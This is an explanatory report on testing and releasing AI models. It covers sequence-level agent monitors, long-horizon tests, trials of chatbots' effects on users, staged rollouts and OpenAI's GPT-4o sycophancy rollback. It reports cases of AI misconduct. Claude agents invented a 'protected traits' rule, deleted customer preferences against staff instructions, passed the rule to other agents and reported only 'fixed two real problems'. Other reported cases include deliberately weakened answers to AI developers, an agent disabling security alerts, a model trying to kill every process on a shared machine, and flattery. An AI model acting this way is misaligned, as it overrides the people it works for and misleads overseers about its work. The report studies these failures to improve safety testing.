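The third change was to supervision. Most safety controls for agents check one action at a time and allow it, block it or ask the user, so they can miss harm that only the whole sequence causes. In a hypothetical case, an agent told to cut storage costs might move a company's old backups to a cheaper service on Monday, then on Thursday delete everything on that service that nobody had opened recently. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they destroy the backups. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a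 false alarm. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated all the misses as low severity. Some readers might consider one of them more serious: the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, and the command happened to time out first.

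OpenAI then restored limited access, and by late July it had seen no serious failure in several weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the post gives no count of tasks and the safeguards faced only situations like those OpenAI had built them from. OpenAI could have tested the monitor harder by setting aside some incidents before designing it and then testing it on those. Still, the order of events is a good model for finding flaws of this kind, because only a few monitored users encountered the failures, the company could stop the deployment, and each failure became a test that could run before the next model's release.

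### The dispute over Claude

Limited internal use worked for OpenAI because the failures were obvious once someone looked. In November 2026, Anthropic and Claude users disagreed about whether there was a failure and, if so, what kind.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) collected the main claims. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote that when people use Claude for machine-learning research, it will "try to sabotage the work at every stage" and then admit a mistake without explaining it. Many Reddit users reported similar experiences, and some suspected Anthropic of hindering potential competitors. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service called Keeper, said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Some readers of his complaint were more troubled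 by the product than by Claude's behavior.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) summarises a timeline that Kozloski published and nobody outside Keeper has verified. By this account, staff told Claude in October to keep every preference that members had listed unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within an hour or two, its helper agents labelled ethnicity and then skin tone as protected traits and shelved them. A review agent later said a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported it had fixed "two real problems". In November, while working on another task, a different agent picked up the rule that these traits were protected. Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

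Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude gets "overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. Users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules. The company had seen the same behaviour in its own work and in Opus 5.5, a model without the latest training changes, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report. Arbus confirmed that in training Fable 5.2, its November model, Anthropic had limited a few skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing low-level code for AI chips, to roughly the level of Opus 5.5. He said the company does not weaken answers while people are using the model.

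Users had reasons to doubt Anthropic's denial. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give AI developers deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it dropped the practice after two days and apologized. Two months earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company had blamed its own engineering mistakes for problems with Claude Code, its programming tool, after weeks of complaints. It had first implied that users were largely at fault.

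In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, the software developer Drew Breunig (2026) offers a third view. He notes that developers now build models to keep working without asking, so the models make many small choices during a job and produce more work than anyone can review. Users who disagree with those choices may see sabotage where others see initiative. In his own experiments with decision models, a passing remark could lead Claude to change many variables before the next run without saying so, and he had to find the changes and start again. He largely fixed the problem with standing instructions that told Claude to freeze the variables and change one at a time. He has had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models stripped of their safety restrictions.

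If that is right, the cause is common to current agents and has little to do with Anthropic's intentions. But this is one person's experience, like each of the complaints on the other side. When Breunig wrote, nobody had published a full session record or a repeatable experiment.

He also explains why Claude's admission of its mistakes proves little. Models nearly always apologise when a user confronts them, even if their choice was a good one, because developers train them to go along with what users want. Anyone can check this by pretending to be angry about good work. Asking "why did you do that?" may still bring up a useful detail from earlier in the session, but the model writes its answer afresh, without a reliable record of its reasons. Kozloski's audit has a related weakness. He asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and that wording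 makes a yes more likely.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's explanation fits Keeper's timeline fairly well, since the rule appears to have started with one helper agent and spread to others. For Keeper, the effect was much the same as sabotage, because the software did something other than what staff had instructed and the reports they received did not mention it. An audit of individual steps would probably also have missed this, because a helper agent that shelves a sensitive trait for review looks conscientious.

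Anthropic could do more to resolve the question than anyone else. It could run long tasks in machine learning and in equally unfamiliar fields, repeat them with several developers' models, and count the unrequested changes. A higher count for Claude only on machine-learning work would support the users. Anthropic's tests have already found a related problem that is easier to detect, which is that the model sometimes stops too soon. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reports that on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These figures come from *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), another iXBT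 report, which adds that changes to the instructions and to the software around the agent reduced the early stopping.

Breunig suspects that developers are badly placed to notice in-house when their models make changes nobody requested. A model's default choices come partly from its developer's engineers, so it tends to guess correctly what they want when their instructions are vague. Outside users with different habits get changes they didn't expect.

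### Designing a long test

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a long context (a lot of text) from a long horizon (a lot of decisions). Padding a short task with documents tests only long context. A test meant to predict behaviour over days needs many dependent decisions, and enough text to force the software to compact the history at least once. It should check the same rules at, say, steps 10, 100 and 1,000, and include prohibitions as well as things the agent must do. The survey also finds that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can finish, so testers should run the model inside the product that users will get.

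In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, an agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. Over more than 200 cycles of work, it referred about two dozen questions to a person. To resemble real work, a test should include such exchanges, with the person sometimes replying late, changing their mind or making the kind of offhand remark that threw off Breunig's experiments. Tools should also fail now and then. Developers can have a second model simulate the tools, as in deployment simulation, but small inaccuracies in its answers may build up over hundreds of calls too.

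Testers can also insert the same early error into a random half of the runs. Any systematic difference in later results must then come from the error rather than from harder tasks. This test measures how often the agent catches a mistake, and long-run reliability seems to depend on that.

A single run shows very little about an agent's ability. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that random errors in choosing tools accumulate gradually during a run, so a capable agent may fail a task that it would usually complete. One remedy, used in the τ-bench test, is to report the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 32% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Chance can also make an agent look better than it is. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR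 introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be random when checked carefully.

As with prompts, repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing on more tasks. If an agent attempts 5 tasks 20 times each, and runs of the same task have fairly similar results (ρ = 0.5 in the formula for the design effect), the 100 runs give about as much information as 10 independent ones.

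Trajectories of several thousand steps are too long for people to read many of them when judging results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* used a language model to classify failures and checked its labels against human annotators' labels. Developers who rely on a model as a judge should make the same check on their longest runs, where the model is most likely to miss something.

Such tests are scarce mainly because they are expensive. METR allowed up to $10,000 in computing and running costs for each run in its speed-up experiment. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 1 coding task in 400 included a seriously unwanted action. At that rate, a tester would need to run about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action, which would cost $12 million at $10,000 per task. Most long tasks cost far less than $10,000, but nobody runs thousands of the longest ones because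 of the expense.

Testing a random sample of single steps is an inexpensive way to plan a long run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this to estimate the error rate and the cost before the full run. By the rule of three, 3,000 steps without an error, the same number as in three 1,000-step runs, would support a claim of 99.9% reliability per step. This method is valid only if each step can be checked separately and the error rate stays the same throughout the run. Both conditions held for the paper's task, the Towers of Hanoi, where the error rate barely changed as the puzzle grew. The error rate of ordinary agents may change during a run, so the sample should include steps from late in real trajectories.

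Agents get far more exposure from staff use than from any test. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, according to iXBT's report on the company's figures. A hundred researchers at that rate would generate about 4,500 hours of agent work daily, on real tasks with real interruptions. If Breunig is right, however, those researchers are the people least likely to notice when an agent's assumptions differ from a customer's.

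## Measuring effects that build up across many users

When people who use a chatbot gradually see less of their friends, there may be no faulty reply to identify, whereas a customer can identify an unrequested change made by an agent. Researchers therefore have to study the users to find the effect.

### What a single conversation leaves out

Some effects on users may take weeks to develop. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for friendship. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people who had the warmer versions wanted AI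 companionship about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than those who had the colder ones. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship.

A harm may also fall on very few people. When a model agrees with a user that the neighbours are behaving oddly, it does most users no harm, but it could feed a delusion in someone who is becoming ill, and the transcript may not show which users are at risk. Averages don't help much here, because if one user in 1,000 becomes lonelier by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ) and nobody else changes, the average moves by a thousandth of a standard deviation.

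A tiny change in every user can also add up to a large effect. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and every user's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice, but the share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, which is about 600,000 more people for every 100 million users.

Effects can also reach people who never use the chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may not call their mother for it, so she loses that conversation too. If an A/B test of a new version puts a mother and child in different groups, the new version affects both groups, so the difference between the groups understates its effect.

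### ChatGPT users who show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It defined the signs, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations in production traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a figure that can be used to convert the results into numbers of people.

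| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.

The estimated number of people affected depends heavily on the grader's error rates. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week and the grader wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000. About 0.05% of users would then be falsely flagged in any given week, leaving only 0.02% correctly flagged for signs of psychosis or mania. If the grader also missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.04%, or 320,000 people. If it raised no false alarms but still missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI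 published neither error rate, but it said that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases and that its estimates may change materially.

These counts do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any week even if they had never used a chatbot, and some of them will write about it to ChatGPT.

OpenAI can measure the model's replies more directly. It estimates that its latest update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania, self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so those standards are somewhat unclear. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard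 safety tests for future models, so it now has pre-deployment tests for problems it had been measuring in production traffic.

### Conversations that could mislead people

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's or let it make value-laden decisions for them. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

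A severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem. In one group of conversations with this problem, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

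When the researchers compared the larger model's grades with human ones, over 95% were within one step. The count of severe cases could still be far off, because a moderate case graded as severe is within one step. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the model graded 1 in 20 moderate cases as severe, the severe count would be 50% too high. The first filter lowers the counts instead, since it wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations that had a moderate or severe problem.

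Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they mostly measured potential effects. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. They treat both figures as lower bounds because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and tell it.

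The researchers also looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to those models, since the kind of people who submit ratings may also have changed.

### Whether chatbots cause harm or attract people in difficulty

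OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these measures. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some significant effects, so early accounts of the trial may include findings that the revision does not support.

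Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavier use, so this part of the trial is no better than a survey at showing cause. The same pattern could appear even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that 10% of people are lonely, and that 40% of lonely people are heavy users compared with 20% of everyone else. Then about 18% of heavy users would be lonely, compared with 8% of light users.

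Following people for longer does not remove the difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left the study, and loneliness could easily be one reason others stayed.

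The best evidence that ordinary use has an effect comes from taking chatbots away from people who use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. On average, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also reported seeing more people. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot.

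The effect is small and its margin of error is wide. Given the p-value of 0.028, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.19, and the researchers had sized the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Participants also knew which group they were in, and after two weeks without AI they could probably guess what result the researchers hoped for. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers also screened out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

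The two trials don't really contradict each other. Fang and colleagues compared kinds of chatbot use and had no group that went without chatbots, so their null result doesn't show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier. Zhao and colleagues compared use with abstinence and found that people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break, while those who used it for more hours a day did not. If heavy daily use caused the harm, the heaviest users should gain most from stopping. Part of the correlation in the MIT trial therefore probably reflects who becomes a heavy user.

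In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or social health, and that the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, though, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, four times what Zhao and colleagues found.

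Kirk and colleagues, with a much larger sample, also found no effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional or social health. They did find growing attachment, with participants reporting more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks passed. This increase was steeper with the warmer versions, even though people found these less engaging over time. The researchers classed anyone who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. About one more person showed these signs for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a colder one. The colder versions were steered to be distant, so replacing one commercial model with a slightly warmer one would presumably affect fewer people.

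In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans were assigned either no chatbot or one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the change was in how they felt about that time.

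The trials suggest that chatbots have a small effect on ordinary adults over a few weeks, and that comparisons of heavy with light users probably exaggerate it. Causation may also run both ways, with lonely people turning to chatbots and then calling their friends less. The trials provide almost no evidence about psychosis and suicide. If 0.07% of participants show signs of psychosis or mania, a trial of 2,028 people would include one or two such people.

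### The number of people a trial needs

Suppose a new model raises the share of users with some serious problem from 0.10% to 0.12%. At 1.2 billion weekly users, that would mean 240,000 more people. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0012, n is about 430,000. A common correction, which allows for the fact that cases come in whole numbers, raises it to about 440,000.

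If 440,000 people used each model, there would be about 440 cases with the old model and 528 with the new one, a difference of 88. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about 31, so 88 is just large enough to detect reliably.

This assumes a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 healthy users, each group needs more than 800,000 people. If it also misses half of the real cases, each group needs about 2.4 million.

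A developer could easily find 880,000 participants after releasing a model, since that is fewer than 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Recruiting that many before release is not feasible. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 to complete the surveys, and at that rate the surveys alone would cost almost $20 million. The study would also need 440,000 members of the public to use the model for weeks, which would amount to releasing it.

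One way to study fewer people is to recruit those at higher risk. If 5% of a vulnerable population has the problem and the new model raises this to 6%, the same 20% relative increase, about 8,200 people in each study group are enough. The obstacle is ethical, since researchers would be exposing vulnerable people to a model they suspect is harmful to them.

Researchers can also score everyone on a survey scale instead of counting crises. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers survey each person several times, as Zhao and colleagues did. Scales work well for detecting small changes across everyone but poorly for detecting a sharp deterioration in a few people.

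Toxicologists estimate the effects of small doses by giving animals large ones and working backwards. Kirk and colleagues' method of adjusting a chatbot's warmth allows something similar, but they found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth and was lower with the warmest chatbot. A developer who tested only an exaggerated version of a new model's personality could therefore conclude that the personality was safer than it is.

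### When everyone uses the same model

Some population effects don't exist until many people use a model. A chatbot may give one advertiser a better slogan than she would have written, but if thousands of advertisers ask for one, they may all get much the same slogan.

Experiments suggest that using AI can make people's ideas more alike. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy produced ideas that raters found more creative. But a reanalysis found that only 6% of the ChatGPT-aided ideas were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working alone. This was the most extreme result among several tasks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares AI-generated and human ideas from four earlier studies. The AI-generated ideas were less varied in all four, though the gap ranged from small to very large.

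An A/B test would tend to miss this, because each user in the test group really does get a better idea. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a way to estimate the problem before release without a trial. They collect ideas from people working alone and from the model working alone, measure how similar pairs of ideas are within each set, and subtract the human figure from the model's. Call the difference Δ. If X other people use the model for the same task, the chance that a given user's idea clashes with at least one of theirs, beyond what would happen without AI, is roughly

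1 − exp(−XΔ)

If Δ is 0.001 and 10,000 people face the same task, a test that gives the model to 1% of them has about 100 users, and the chance of a clash is about 10%. If half of the 10,000 adopt the model after release, the chance is over 99%.

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans for a smartphone and unusual uses for everyday objects. All three models' ideas were more alike than people's. Making the output more random or giving the model a range of personalities narrowed the gap, so a developer could narrow it before release. But people edit what a model suggests, and the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the probability of a clash, so the method is probably better at ranking models than at predicting how many slogans will coincide.

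*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines how the variety of people's combined work changes as more of them adopt AI. When all adopters worked with the same agent, quality rose and effort fell, but collective variety declined as adoption grew. The researchers fitted curves to this decline to predict it in new settings. A developer could use such curves to estimate how much a small trial understates the eventual effect.

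When effects spread between people who know each other, researchers can randomize whole schools, companies or towns, so that most people a participant talks to are assigned to the same condition. This requires a larger sample than randomizing individuals because outcomes within a group are correlated, the same design effect that makes similar test prompts less informative. With groups of 100 people and a correlation of only ρ = 0.01, the sample has to double.

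### What developers can try before release

Having language models play the users is the cheapest option. *SimAI* (2026) describes simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities, such as a tendency toward delusions, who have long conversations with the model under test. The usual alternative is to have psychologists play these users, which is hard to repeat thousands of times. The paper states that its safety estimates depend on how clinically realistic the simulator is, and it leaves to future work whether the findings hold for expert role-play or real conversations.

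Simulated users may not behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more like one another and more cooperative. They volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong, and those asked to rate the agent often gave higher ratings than people did. The tasks were practical, but the same differences would matter in a mental-health test. A simulated patient who explains her delusion clearly in the first message and readily accepts advice is probably much easier to help than a real one.

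*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a problem with experiments that use a model to simulate users. In a real experiment, random assignment keeps the two groups alike. In a simulated one, changing the description of the treatment may also change the kind of user the model simulates. For instance, if the prompt mentions three weeks of daily conversations with a flattering chatbot, the model may simulate someone who was lonely to begin with. The comparison then has the same flaw as a survey of heavy and light users, because the groups may have differed before the treatment.

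Researchers can use simulated users to test how a model answers a lonely person, but it is hard to see how this could show whether the model makes anyone lonelier, because a simulated user has no friends to lose touch with.

Paid trials with real people can measure these effects, within limits. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks, and a developer could run a trial of that size on a candidate model. The main drawback is the time it takes. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a month-long trial of each would have taken up five months of that year. Four weeks may also be too short. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, differences in how competent and independent people felt appeared only at the follow-up, two weeks after the abstinence ended.

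The remaining option is a proxy that testers can measure quickly in the model's replies and that they believe leads to the harm. Sycophancy scores are the obvious candidate and have some experimental support. Ibrahim and colleagues changed only how their chatbots responded to users' views, checked that the agreeable one agreed more, and then observed the effects on users. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. This fits the fall in social satisfaction over three weeks in a separate group. However, the chatbots were deliberately made to differ greatly in how much they agreed with users, so the trial doesn't show what a slight increase in a sycophancy score would do.

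There is some evidence that test scores predict how a model's replies change in production traffic, though not how those replies affect people. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October version of GPT-5 scored 0.976 on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 0.507 for the August version. Failures fell 95% on the test and an estimated 80% or so in real use. For mental health, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, so failures fell 90% on the test, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. The test results matched the direction of the change, but the share of failures that remained in real use was three to four times as large as the tests implied. This is consistent with OpenAI's warning that its test error rates don't represent average traffic.

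User approval is the easiest proxy for developers to collect, but it can be misleading here. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the three styles of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had also done well on approval. Early approval fades, too. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

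OpenAI used deployment simulation to forecast a model's replies before release, then checked the forecast afterwards. None of these teams did the same for effects on users. Kirk and colleagues came closest. They had another model score the warmth of 100 models on the same test prompts and estimated that the typical 2025 release is a little below the level of warmth at which attachment to their chatbot peaks. This implies a prediction about the users of those models, but only the companies that run them have the long-term records of individual users needed to test it.

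## Widening a release in stages

A developer can't recruit 880,000 people to try a model before release, but it can choose how many users get the model first. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, stop or go back. The usual order is staff, selected testers, a small share of users, then everyone.

### What each stage can reveal

The staff stage is a good place to look for severe faults, especially in agents with broad permissions, because staff use the model for real work and the developer can ask them what happened and cut off access quickly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an employee who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A test writer would probably not have thought of that case. OpenAI also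 found the faults in its long-running model at this stage, and paused it. The developer uses this stage to decide whether the model is safe to give to outsiders.

Selected testers include red teams, business customers and volunteers. They use the model in ways that staff don't, and because they signed up to comment, they probably report more of the faults they see. Microsoft's Bing preview was a very large stage of this kind. The developer has to decide which faults to fix before widening the release, and whether to impose limits such as Microsoft's cap on the length of a chat.

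Next, the developer runs an A/B test on a small share of users. Because it assigns the new version at random, it can attribute a difference between the groups to the model, which it can't do with volunteers. Whether it then judges the new version better than the old one depends on what it measures.

Full release exposes the rarest faults, as well as effects that appear only with many users, such as thousands of advertisers getting similar slogans. The developer still has to decide whether to keep the model, correct it or withdraw it, and withdrawal is quick only if the old version is ready to run.

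The stages differ enormously in exposure. The volumes below are invented, and the flaw occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000.

| Stage | Conversations a day | Cases of the flaw a day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | 0.1 | Can outsiders use it? |
| Selected testers | 100,000 | 1 | Which faults need fixing first? |
| 1% of users | 1 million | 10 | Is it better than the old version? |
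| Everyone | 100 million | 1,000 | Keep, correct or withdraw it? |

Staff would meet this flaw about once in ten days, and the person who met it might shrug it off.

### Counting the cases before a fix

Suppose that users report one case in 100, that the developer needs 10 reports to notice a pattern, and that a fix takes 3 days, during which the flaw keeps occurring.

If everyone gets the model at once, there are 1,000 cases and 10 reports on the first day, and the developer notices the problem at the end of that day. Another 3,000 cases occur during the fix, for a total of about 4,000.

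If 1% of users get the model, there are 10 cases a day and one report every ten days. The developer notices after about 100 days, when there have again been 1,000 cases. Only 30 more occur while the developer fixes the flaw, for a total of about 1,030.

In general,

cases = R/q + s × D × T

where R is the number of reports needed, q the share of cases that users report, s the share of users who have the model, D the number of cases a day at full release, and T the number of days until the flaw stops. The share of users appears only in the second term. It takes 1,000 cases to produce 10 reports, however slowly the cases arrive. A slow release therefore saves the cases that occur during the fix, while better monitoring saves the ones that occur before anyone notices.

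The two work best together:

| How the developer learns of cases | Everyone at once | 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users report 1 in 100 | 4,000 cases, noticed in 1 day | 1,030 cases, noticed in 100 days |
| Users report 1 in 10 | 3,100 cases, noticed in about 2 hours | 130 cases, noticed in 10 days |
| A grader catches half | 3,020 cases, noticed in about half an hour | 50 cases, noticed in 2 days |

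The last row assumes the grader raises few enough false alarms that the 5 real cases it catches each day at the 1% stage can still be found among them.

Developers are unlikely to hold a model at 1% for 100 days. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, the next update would often arrive before then. A stage that ends before anyone notices the flaw does not reduce the total number of cases. After a week at 1%, there would have been about 70 cases and a roughly even chance of no reports. If the developer then released the model to everyone, it would notice the flaw after about 930 more cases, and another 3,000 would occur during the fix, so the total would still be 4,000.

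Widening in steps is a reasonable compromise. If the release stayed at 1% for ten days and then widened to 10%, the developer would notice the flaw after about 19 days, with 1,300 cases in total.

The developer can also shorten T by switching users back to the old version, which protects them from the flaw before a repaired model is ready. If switching everyone back takes one day instead of three, a full release causes 2,000 cases instead of 4,000.

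Delaying an update can also cause harm, because the update may fix an existing fault. An argument for caution has to count the harm from both versions. Suppose the old version has a different, equally serious fault in 3 out of 100,000 conversations, and the new version removes it. Keeping 99% of users on the old version then allows 2,970 cases of the old fault each day, to avoid a new fault that would cause 1,000.

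The most doubtful assumption is that users report a fixed share, q, of cases. People report answers they dislike, so if they like the flaw, q may be close to zero, and the number of cases before anyone notices has no obvious limit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff watched early use and feedback over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of this behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

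In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer explanation followed on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss problems that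 appear only when they are combined.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. None of that work had become part of the release process, so no test in the process measured sycophancy.

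OpenAI went with its good test results over a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first account as thin, thought this decision was the biggest mistake. He was also surprised that the company had apparently not trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

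OpenAI promised a number of changes:

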